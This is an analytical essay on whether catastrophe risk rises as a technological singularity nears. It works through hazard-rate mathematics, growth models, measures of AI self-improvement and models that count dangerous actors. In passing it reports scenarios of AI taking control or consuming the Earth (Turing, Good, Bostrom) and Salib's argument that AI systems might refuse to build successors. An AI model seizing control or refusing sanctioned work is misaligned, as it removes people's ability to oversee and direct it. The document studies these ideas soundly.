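# Does catastrophe become more likely as a technological singularity approaches?

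## What do "singularity" and "planet-destroying event" mean, and what is being asked?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology changes too fast for humans to follow or control. Some writers think that as a civilisation approaches this point, its tools grow more powerful and new ones arrive faster, so its yearly chance of destroying itself rises. This idea draws on writing about runaway machine intelligence and about human extinction, both of which use their main terms loosely. "Singularity" has at least three meanings, and "destroying the planet" can mean anything from the fall of civilisation to the scattering of the Earth's rock into space. "More likely" can refer to risk per year, risk per invention or risk over the whole approach, and these may not rise together.

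### Senses of the word "singularity"

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a quantity stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. Its application to human history is known second-hand, from Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human life could not go on as before. Ulam gives no mechanism or date, and his sentence does not mention thinking machines. A page later, he notes that von Neumann wrongly thought a calamity was extremely likely almost immediately after the Second World War.

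Later writers meant different things by "singularity". In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, sorted these meanings into three schools: accelerating change, intelligence explosion, and "event horizon", a limit on what anyone can predict.

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological progress speeds up because better tools make it quicker to build the next ones. A stronger version adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, closely enough to predict when advances will come. But an exponential curve has no special point, because a quantity that doubles every ten years does so in every decade and never reaches infinity. The singularity in this sense is the moment when change becomes too fast for humans to understand, so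 its date depends as much on human understanding as on the curve. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seems to have meant something like this in July 2026, when he said that the world was now in the singularity and also that the transition was one exponential with no decisive tipping point.

In an intelligence explosion, machines design successively better machines. Alan Turing expected a version of the outcome. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a 1951 text in which Turing thought that machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control. The statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, observed that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good (1966), in *Speculations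 Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article usually dated to 1965, put the argument in its standard form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than humans can, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that people who quote him sometimes omit.

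The argument works only if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, a condition that Good's wording leaves out. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is one half, an initial improvement leads to only one more in total (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on), and the process dies out.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) separates growth in intelligence from growth in speed. For speed, he takes up an older argument in which programs design the processors they run on, and processor speed doubles with every two years of design work. Each doubling halves the time needed for the next, so the first takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the whole endless series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years. A quantity that would reach infinity at a definite date like this has a finite-time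 singularity. Chalmers grants that known physics rules out the infinity but leaves room for machines far faster and more intelligent than people. The speed of a real feedback loop would depend on what each round requires. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a software explosion, in which the main delay is the time needed to train new models, and slower kinds that also require better chip technology or, slowest of all, new chip factories.

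Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, defined the singularity mainly by its unpredictability. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he argued that once minds greater than human drive progress, the world reaches a point where "our models must be discarded". He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Rapid progress alone did not meet his definition, because without superhuman minds he expected more new technology than anyone would ever properly absorb.

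Yudkowsky pointed out that these ideas support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong ones. For example, extending a smooth curve through the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to 2099 contradicts both Vinge, who held that nobody can predict past that arrival, and Good, who held that progress would speed up at that point. The ideas also imply different patterns of risk. Under accelerating change, risk accumulates over decades from many technologies, whereas an intelligence explosion would concentrate much of it in a single episode. If Vinge is right about prediction, a graph of risk that climbs smoothly to the singularity is least reliable near the singularity, where it is steepest, because the models behind it stop working there.

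It also matters whether a catastrophe comes before or after the singularity. Vinge lists physical extinction among the possibilities for the era after superhuman machines arrive. Chalmers counts disasters such as nuclear war as "defeaters", his term for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build more intelligent ones. A defeater comes before the singularity and may prevent it. The claim that catastrophe becomes more likely as a singularity approaches is about the period before it, so it includes defeaters. A machine that kills everyone halfway through an intelligence explosion is a borderline case, and anyone who estimates the risk has to say whether they count it as before or after.

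### Grades of destruction

Chalmers lists "the power to destroy the planet" among the dangers of an intelligence explosion. At its most severe, this would mean dismantling the Earth so that its matter no longer holds together as a planet. A less severe event could sterilise the Earth, killing all life but leaving the planet intact. Still less severe events could kill all humans but spare much other life, or end civilisation but leave some people alive. The term "planet-destroying event" covers dismantling, sterilisation and human extinction, so anyone who uses it has to say which they mean.

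The energy needed to pull all of the Earth's matter apart against gravity is called its gravitational binding energy. We can calculate it by adding up the work needed to carry the planet far away shell by shell, outermost first. For a ball of uniform density, the total is 3GM²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and R the radius. With the Earth's mass and radius, that is 2.24 × 10³² joules. The real Earth is denser towards the centre, which raises the figure to about 2.5 × 10³² joules. The Sun emits that much energy in roughly a week. At its present rate, humanity would take about 4 × 10¹¹ years to use that much, nearly thirty times the age of the universe.

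| Event or quantity | Energy (joules) | Years of present human energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion of the world's nuclear arsenal | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.02 (a week) |
| Human energy use in one year | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Chicxulub asteroid impact, 66 million years ago | about 10²³ to 10²⁴ | 160 to 1,600 |
| Evaporating all surface water on Earth | 5.2 × 10²⁷ | 8 million |
| Collision that probably formed the Moon | 2 × 10³¹ | 32 billion |
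| Dismantling the Earth | 2.5 × 10³² | 400 billion |

The Chicxulub impact, which wiped out the dinosaurs other than birds, released at least eight thousand times the energy of all the nuclear weapons now in existence, yet plenty of life survived. Evaporating the oceans, a rough threshold for sterilising the planet, would take thousands of times more energy than the impact released. Pulling the Earth apart against its own gravity would take nearly 50,000 times as much energy as evaporating the oceans. The collision that probably formed the Moon had about a twelfth of the energy needed to pull the Earth apart, and it left a planet behind.

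Present energy use may be the wrong measure if growth accelerates. If human energy use grew by 2% every year, a single year's use would match the Earth's binding energy after about 1,350 years, rather than 400 billion. But after only about 460 years it would match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and if people released that energy here, the surface would become too hot to live on. Human extinction would then come about nine centuries before anyone could take the planet apart. The literal destruction of the planet is therefore remote, and most authors who write about the end of the world mean the end of people.

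Energy is a poor guide to extinction risk, because something that copies itself needs very little of it at the start. In *Existential Risks*, an early survey, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) ranks possible causes of extinction. They include an engineered virus, which would threaten humans and spare most other life, and microscopic self-replicating robots that could consume the whole biosphere. Another is a superintelligent machine that is given a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. This last case would literally dismantle the Earth, but for its inhabitants it would differ little from extinction by a means that needs less energy.

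Bostrom classifies risks by scope, which may be personal, local or global, and by intensity, which may be endurable or terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal: it would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A catastrophe can therefore qualify without killing everyone, but the end of civilisation qualifies only if humanity never recovers. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable. He does not count a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan as existential either, although it might be terminal for the cities attacked. An all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have qualified. Taken literally, the definition might not cover a case in which machines killed all humans and carried on by themselves, because intelligence that originated on Earth would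 arguably survive. Counting human extinction as an existential catastrophe, whatever follows it, avoids this problem.

### Hazard rates, states and transitions

The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. Adding it up over a period gives the cumulative risk, H, and the probability of surviving the period is e^(−H). At a steady hazard rate of 0.2% a year, H over a century is 100 × 0.002 = 0.2, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.2), or about 82%, and the chance of catastrophe is about 18%. This is slightly below 20% because a civilisation can perish in a given year only if it has survived all the earlier ones. At the same rate, the chance of survival falls to 50% after about 350 years. If the hazard rate changes over time, the probability of survival is still e^(−H), where H is the area under the hazard rate's curve.

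These probabilities are usually degrees of belief. Before the first atomic explosion, in 1945, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people can act only on their best estimate. A hazard rate in this sense can therefore rise because the world has become more dangerous or because someone has discovered an existing danger. It can also fall because people have been reassured, even if the world is no safer.

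A single yearly figure also mixes two kinds of risk: state risk, which lasts as long as a civilisation stays at a given level of technology, and transition risk, which comes once, in the step from one level to the next. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, traces the distinction to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*. Its example of state risk is asteroids. Without any defence, an impact by 2030 is more probable than an impact by 2029 because there is more time for one to happen. The overall risk from a transition, however, does not generally depend on how long the transition takes. The entry concludes that most existential risk lies in moving to new states, on the grounds that most of it is human-made and human-made dangers tend to be transition risks. That inference is loose, because some human-made dangers are state risks. Nuclear arsenals,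 for example, remain dangerous for as long as the weapons stand ready.

The distinction between state risk and transition risk affects whether haste is wise. Suppose that the present state carries a risk of 0.2% a year, that some new technology would end that risk for good, and that introducing it today would carry a one-off risk of 10%. Waiting 25 years would mean about 5% in state risk, so the delay lowers the total risk only if the extra preparation brings the transition risk below about 5.4%. Good opened his article by asserting that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Building it early is sensible if the state risk is high and the machine would remove it, but dangerous if most of the risk comes from the machine.

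### Three claims that are easily confused

An early explicit form of the claim is the blog post *An Existential Risk Singularity?* (2009), which postulates a future point at which the creation of existential risks outruns the human capacity to comprehend, mitigate and control them. The argument is that nearly all such risks come from technology, whose development is exponential, and a count of risks that has grown since 1945 serves as evidence. A reader who agrees with this might be agreeing with any of the following:

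1. The risk per year rises as the singularity approaches.
2. The risk per technological step rises, so that each new technology tends to be more dangerous than the one before.
3. The total risk before the singularity is high.

None of these follows from either of the others. Suppose the approach consists of ten technological steps, each with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The first step takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in the speed explosion. The hazard rate is 0.01% a year during the first step, 0.02% during the second, and 0.04% during the third. By the tenth, which lasts about a week, it has reached 5.12% a year. The yearly risk has grown 512-fold, while the risk per step has stayed the same. The chance of catastrophe over the whole twenty years is still only about 10 × 0.1% = 1%. That may well be far too high a risk to take with human survival,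 but it does not make catastrophe probable.

The total risk can also be high even if the risk per year never rises. A constant risk of 0.2% a year gives an 86% chance of catastrophe over a thousand years. Risk per step can also rise while risk per year falls, if the steps come more slowly. For example, if the risk of a step doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% but the step takes thirty years instead of ten, the risk per year drops from 0.01% to about 0.007%.

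Acceleration alone therefore supports only the claim about yearly risk. It packs the same steps into fewer years, which raises the hazard rate without changing the sum of the transition risks. It even reduces the total state risk, since a civilisation spends less time in a dangerous condition. At 0.2% a year, the total risk is about 4% over an approach of twenty years, against 18% over a hundred. A high total requires dangerous steps, a long stay in a dangerous state, or a great many steps. The number of steps is easy to underestimate when they keep getting shorter. In the example of the ten steps, another ninety on the same schedule would fit into the following week and raise the chance of catastrophe from 1% to about 9.5%.

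## How could anyone tell that a singularity is near?

Testing whether risk rises towards a singularity requires a way to measure how near the singularity is. If a growing quantity has a finite-time singularity, the measure is the number of years left until it. Exponential growth has no such singularity. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) contrasts exponential growth such as 2^t, which is finite at every t, with hyperbolic growth such as 1/(1 − t), which has no finite value at t = 1. Walsh, a computer scientist, objects that many people who predict a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth.

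One equation describes both kinds of growth. Suppose a quantity A grows at a rate of kA^r, where k and r are constants. If r = 1, A grows by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. If r = 2, the percentage rises in proportion to A. Starting from A₀, the quantity after t years is then A₀/(1 − kA₀t), which becomes infinite when t = 1/(kA₀). The same happens at some finite date for any r above 1. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, but with r = 2 each doubling takes half the time that remains before A becomes infinite. If 100 years remain, A doubles in 50 years, then in 25, then in 12.5.

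### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published such a date in *Science*. In most species, crowding slows population growth. They suggested that people might be different, because people communicate and can act together against nature, so that a larger population might grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found the curve that fitted them best:

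N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The curve becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. The choice of day seems to have been a joke, but the fit was good, with a typical error of about 7%. The margin of error on the date was five and a half years either way.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
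|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For more than thirty years, the world's population exceeded the formula's prediction. Umpleby published an article in *Science* in 1987 entitled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that the population was still above the prediction as late as 1994. By 2000, the prediction was about 12% too high. On 13 November 2026, the world has about 8.3 billion people, and the population is growing by less than 1% a year.

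The growth rate showed much earlier than the total that the formula was failing. The formula requires annual growth of 0.99 divided by the years remaining until the singularity, which comes to 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% in 1980 and 53% at the start of 2025. According to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the real rate peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. By 1980 it was below the rate the formula required, although the total stayed above the formula's curve for about another fifteen years.

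The demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that accompanies rising living standards, explains the formula's failure better than a shortage of resources does. For most of history, more people produced more ideas, which produced more food and so more people. This feedback loop ended once richer families chose to have fewer children, because extra output no longer led to more people. *End of the world in 2026?*, an online note about the formula, attributes the failure to the formula's neglect of finite resources. But population growth slowed while most people were becoming richer and better fed, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage.

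### Later dates

Other fits have produced dates close to von Foerster's. In 2018 the social scientist Andrey Korotayev re-analysed two lists of turning points in the history of life and civilisation, one compiled by the physicist Alexander Panov and the other used by Kurzweil. In both, the gaps between events shrink hyperbolically, towards 2027 in Panov's list and 2029 in Kurzweil's. Korotayev expects change to start slowing down around then. The evidence is weaker than the close fit suggests, because the compilers chose which events to count. People remember the recent past in more detail than the remote past, so almost any such list will cluster near its author's own time.

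Roodman studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thinks it reflects the capacity to innovate better than population does. His series runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and his model includes random shocks, which can represent events such as plagues or an early industrial revolution. In projections from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is 1 in 10⁶⁹. These figures assume that the model is right, but Roodman shows that growth was faster in the nineteenth century than the model predicts from earlier history, and has been slower than it predicts since 1990.

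A predicted singularity date that is always a few decades away is suspect, because mistaking exponential growth for hyperbolic growth would produce one. With r = 2, the time remaining is 1 divided by the growth rate, so anyone who assumes hyperbolic growth and sees an economy growing at 3% a year will put the singularity about 33 years ahead. If growth is still 3% ten years later, the same calculation again gives 33 years, and the predicted date has moved ten years later. If growth were really hyperbolic, the growth rate would have risen enough to keep the predicted date the same.

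The world's richest economies have grown more like the exponential. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that their output per person has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although the growth of world output accelerated over the past 10,000 years. He explains both facts by the demographic transition, before which higher output led to more people, who produced more ideas and raised output further. AI might restore this feedback loop even if people have few children, since a company that earns more can buy more computers to run more artificial researchers.

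Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. He takes the infinity as a sign that some factor missing from the model must eventually matter. For example, when he added natural resources that the economy uses up faster than they recover, output exploded and then collapsed. If so, a fitted date is at most a time before which the pattern of growth has to change, whether for better or worse.

### A date for self-improving machines

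*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) applies the same mathematics to AI alone. While humans do the engineering, AI improves exponentially, by about 59% a year, a figure based on processor speeds. Once AI is as intelligent as its engineers, it replaces them, and its growth rate then rises with its intelligence, so that r = 2. If humans start out 100 times as intelligent as AI, then in this model AI catches up in about ten years and becomes infinitely intelligent 2.2 years later.

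The hundredfold gap is little more than a guess, but an error of a factor of ten would move the date by only five years. The exponent r matters far more, because Kendiukhov's model diverges only if r is greater than 1. If the growth rate does not jump when the machines take over, the divergence comes 2.2/(r − 1) years later, which is 22 years for r = 1.1 and 220 years for r = 1.01. Kendiukhov concedes that nobody can work out r from the present trend, since today's growth is compatible with any value.

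Even an exponent above 1 may not produce a singularity. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that a real feedback loop moves in steps, because people or machines have to design and train each system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of one step the generation time. He proves that a finite-time singularity needs infinitely many steps in a finite period, as well as gains that add up without limit. If every step takes at least a month, there can be no such singularity, however large the gains.

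The speed explosion described by Chalmers meets Ord's condition because each round takes half as long as the last. Real generation times probably cannot shrink to zero, so Ord thinks it plausible that growth would accelerate while machines take over the work, settle into a faster exponential, and finally level off. Rising growth rates alone do not show that a singularity is close. If AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would never become infinite.

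### Objections to the singularity itself

Walsh gives several reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will run away at all, although he expected in 2016 that machines would surpass humans within 30 or 40 years. One of the strongest, in his view, is that skill at a task differs from skill at improving one's own ability. For instance, deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but that progress had not made deep learning itself any better. This was a fair description of 2016 but is no longer accurate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of its Claude models with human researchers in making decisions about AI research. A model tested in April 2026 beat the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but AI has begun to make the kind of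 contribution to its own development that Walsh found missing.

Walsh also argues from diminishing returns. If each generation of AI improves by half as much as the one before, intelligence never gets beyond double its starting level. But the result depends on how fast the gains shrink. Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues from empirical evidence that gains shrink quickly, and that the hypothesis rests on "undersupported growth assumptions". A *Summary* of his paper cites drug and agricultural research as fields in which each advance costs more than the last, and adds that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

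Economists usually express this difficulty by writing the rate of progress as proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes the percentage growth of technology slow down. But if A is the efficiency of AI software, and AI does the research, then doubling A also doubles the number of researchers that the same computers can run. Agriculture lacked this feedback, because better harvests did not multiply the number of agronomists. With the feedback, the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β, and percentage growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. An explosion is therefore possible even if ideas become harder to find, as long as the supply of researchers grows fast enough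 to compensate.

Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for anyone who expects unlimited growth. Suppose that AI can do 90% of research work instantly and the remaining 10% still takes as long as before. Research then goes ten times faster, and further improvement in the 90% cannot make it any faster. Thorstad is right that a single bottleneck of this kind would prevent a finite-time singularity, but it would still allow a very rapid transition. As Ord observes, a tenfold speed-up produces a decade of progress in a year. The same is true of Walsh's points about physical limits and problems that no computer can solve. They imply that intelligence has a limit, but he admits that there is no reason to think human intelligence is close to it.

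In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib raises the possibility that capable AI systems would refuse to build more powerful successors, because they could not be sure that the successors would share their goals. Humans have the same reason not to build machines more capable than themselves, but they are trying to build them anyway.

These replies show that an explosion is possible, but not that λ is greater than β or that bottlenecks will be overcome, so Thorstad's complaint about the lack of support remains largely unanswered.

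### Where AI acceleration stands

METR, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, measures progress by time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's figures were 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023; 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025; and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

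Hyperbolic growth requires a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and later estimates do not show the fall continuing. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), found a doubling time of 4.2 months using a stricter success rate of 80%, and Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), put it at roughly four months. METR's present tasks have also reached the limit of what they can measure. METR rated Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" in the spring of 2026 and considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

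An infinite time horizon would not amount to a singularity. Ord notes that a system that never failed at METR's kind of task would have an infinite horizon, even if it were poor at learning or original thought.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the rate of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024, to about 15 points a year. In September 2026 it put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The index therefore shows one acceleration followed by steady progress.

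Steady progress on one scale can be exponential on another, and Walsh makes a similar point about measures of intelligence. But Ord shows that a finite-time singularity would still appear on a logarithmic scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. If the index were the logarithm of some hyperbolically growing ability, it would curve upwards ever more steeply, and so far it does not.

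Anthropic has published a more direct measure of self-improvement, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The company reported in September that this share had risen from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share cannot exceed 100%, so its rapid growth has to end whether or not progress explodes. It also goes up without any acceleration if Claude leads work that humans would have done just as fast.

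Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback itself. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computers stopped growing. At present neither has stopped: the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so money could account for much of the recent speed. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

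1. the return to research, meaning how much the algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort;
2. the increase in effective research effort from more capable AI;
3. the increase in AI capability from better algorithms.

They put the first number at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.15. This means one extra point on the Epoch index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. The index rose 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026, so that gain comes to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably exaggerated, and they conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, although it seems to be strengthening.

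This conclusion is fragile. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but published estimates differ. A tenfold annual improvement would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimate of 9%, while a 2.5-fold improvement would raise it to about 18%. The 9% is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain came from the most recent eight points, the current figure would be about 17%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

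### What "closer" can mean

Nobody has a reliable date for a singularity, so its closeness cannot yet be measured in years. For AI, it can be measured by how near the feedback is to sustaining itself. Multiplying the three numbers of Cunningham and colleagues gives a feedback strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. In their model, when growth is steady, feedback of strength s makes algorithms improve 1/(1 − s) times as fast as they would without it. This is about 2.3 times at 0.56, five times at 0.8 and ten times at 0.9. The same error in s changes this multiple more as s nears 1, so the measure is least precise where people would most want to rely on it. The generation time would be a useful second measure, because a loop that takes months cannot run away in days. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report it.

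To assess whether risk rises as a singularity nears, people need an observable measure of nearness, such as the ability of the best machines or the speed at which that ability grows. These measures can lead to different conclusions. Between late 2024 and September 2026, the top score on the Epoch index rose by about 25 points, while its rate of increase hardly changed. Over that period, danger should have grown if it depends on how capable the machines are, but stayed about the same if it depends on how fast they improve.

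## What happens to risk when more people gain more dangerous tools?

Technology can make the world more dangerous even if nobody becomes more hostile, because it gives more people destructive power. In 1945, only a government with a huge industrial programme could build an atomic bomb. If a university laboratory, and later a hobbyist, could do comparable damage, the number of people able to cause a catastrophe would grow from a handful to thousands or millions. Models of this process do not require a singularity, only a growing number of people with the means to cause a catastrophe, each with some small chance of doing so.

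### A fixed number of actors

The physician John Sotos gives the simplest version in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). He supposes that E people or groups can end civilisation, and that each has the same probability P of doing so in any one year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does so in a given year is (1 − P)^E, and the chance that civilisation survives for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey). For small P, the hazard rate is about EP per year, and the median lifetime, at which the chance of survival has fallen to half, is about 0.7/(EP) years.

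In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) calculates how long civilisation would last if each actor had a one-in-a-million chance of ending it each year. The median lifetime is 231 years with 3,000 actors and 23 years with 30,000. Roughly 180,000 scientists published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and if all of them could end civilisation, the median would be 3.8 years. If the project required a billion dollars instead of expertise, 2,755 people and families would qualify, and the median would be 251 years. These last two estimates differ by a factor of more than sixty, and the equation cannot show which one applies because that depends on whether expertise or money is the scarce resource.

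The largest count, 180,000 people, is hard to reconcile with experience. It implies a hazard rate of 18% a year, which would give civilisation only about a 17% chance of surviving the ten years from 2016 to 2025. Survival alone is weak evidence against that rate, since only survivors can check. But a population that produced a civilisation-ending attack every five or six years would presumably also produce many failed and lesser attacks that left witnesses. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, find that the few groups with such ambitions have fallen far short of the means. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low a yearly chance of attack for each person who knows how to carry one out. If he is right, very few of the 180,000 can have that knowledge.

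His catastrophe is also milder than a planet-destroying event. He defines the end of civilisation as either extinction or a profound loss of technology, for instance to a level that makes interstellar communication impossible. People could survive such a loss and rebuild, so the median time to extinction would be longer than his figures, though nobody knows by how much.

Sotos also considered what happens if E, the number of actors, grows. If it rises by 1% a year, a civilisation's median lifetime falls from 600 years to about 190. After 190 years, there are between six and seven times as many actors as at the start. Growth of 1% a year is slow by the standards of technology, and world population grew faster than that for most of the past century.

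### An exponentially growing number

Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, assume much faster growth. In their main example, the number of dangerous actors doubles every two years, a rate they borrow from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about that often. They reason that as dangerous equipment becomes cheaper, more people can afford it. They calculate that, because wealth is so unequal, halving the price of something roughly triples the number of people who can buy it. They also expect each technology to become more dangerous and new kinds of danger to appear. They conclude that the probability of catastrophe rises from negligible to near certainty within a "dangerous decade", which could begin as early as the 2020s.

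The paper is an unfinished draft that still contains the authors' queries to each other and a row of question marks in place of one equation. Work on it stopped in 2018, according to a note on the version that Shovelain and Turchin released on the EA Forum.

The draft's central formula is at first correct, multiplying together the chances of surviving each successive year. A commenter then asks why the growing number of actors can't be put into Sotos's formula for a fixed number, and the graph and table that follow are calculated that way. This overstates the risk because it treats everyone who is dangerous in year 20 as if they had been dangerous since year 0. The plotted curve also doubles every 1.4 years rather than every two.

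The correct method is to add up the yearly hazards. If there are n₀ actors at the start, each with a yearly probability p, and their number grows at a rate k, the hazard rate after t years is n₀pe^(kt), and the cumulative risk over T years is:

H = (n₀p/k)(e^(kT) − 1)

The chance of survival is again e^(−H). Shovelain and Turchin criticise Sotos for assuming that the number of actors stays fixed, but he had already let E grow in this way in an appendix.

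Suppose there is one actor at the start, p is 0.00001 (one in 100,000), and the number of actors doubles every two years, so k is 0.35. The chance that a catastrophe has occurred by year 20 is only 3%, although the number of actors has passed 1,000. The chance reaches 10% near year 24, with about 3,700 actors, and 95% near year 33, with about 104,000.

| Assumption | Year risk passes 10% | Year risk passes 50% | Year risk passes 95% |
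|---|---|---|---|
| Actors double every two years, p = 0.00001 | 24 | 29 | 33 |
| The same, by the draft's shortcut | 18 | 23 | 27 |
| p ten times smaller | 30 | 36 | 40 |
| Actors double every four years | 43 | 54 | 63 |
| p also doubles every two years | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Number of actors stops growing at 1,000 | 28 | 86 | 317 |

The shortcut therefore puts the danger about six years too early but hardly changes the shape of the curve. Shovelain and Turchin were right that if the doubling time is two years, exponential growth would concentrate most of the risk in about a decade.

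They compare this pattern to human ageing. In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that the adult death rate rises exponentially with age, which leads to the same formula for H. The rate doubles about every eight years. Few people die at 40 and almost nobody reaches 110, even though nothing special happens at any age in between. A civilisation whose hazard rate followed Gompertz's law would also have an old age, a period during which survival quickly became unlikely, but no fixed date of death.

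The length of that period depends only on the growth rate, as long as the risk at the start is small. For the total risk to go from 10% to 95%, H has to rise 28-fold, from 0.105 to 3.0, which takes about 4.8 doublings. That is just under ten years with a two-year doubling time and 48 years with a ten-year doubling time. The starting number of actors and the value of p only move the period earlier or later. With a two-year doubling time, a tenfold smaller p delays it by 6.6 years, since the number of actors grows tenfold in that time. A tenfold error in p therefore matters little here, although it would change Sotos's lifetimes by a factor of ten. An error in the doubling time matters more because it changes the length of the period.

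The chance that catastrophe comes before a singularity then depends on when the singularity arrives. On the same assumptions, that chance would be 3% for a singularity in year 20, 61% for one in year 30, and almost 100% for one in year 40. As with a constant yearly risk, an earlier singularity is safer than a later one, provided that it ends the danger.

If each actor also becomes more dangerous, the two growth rates add. When the number of actors and p, each actor's yearly probability of causing a catastrophe, both double every two years, the hazard rate doubles every year and the window shrinks to less than five years. Shovelain and Turchin also let p grow faster than exponentially, which makes catastrophe almost inevitable within a single doubling. That result is an artefact of the formula they plot, in which p passes 100% before the end of the third year. The draft includes a comment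 about whether to prevent this.

The argument depends on how quickly the number of people able to cause a global catastrophe doubles. The evidence cited for this is only indirect, namely the falling price of reading DNA and a tenfold yearly rise, since 2015, in enrolments on machine-learning courses. But a student on such a course is a long way from being able to end civilisation, and cheaper equipment matters little if skill remains scarce. Kallenborn and Ackerman do report "deskilling" in biotechnology, meaning that work which once needed an experienced specialist now needs less training, but they also report that experts disagree about how far the remaining obstacles will hold. The number of people able to cause a catastrophe may be growing quickly, but nobody has counted them, so nobody can know how often their number doubles.

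### Who would want to?

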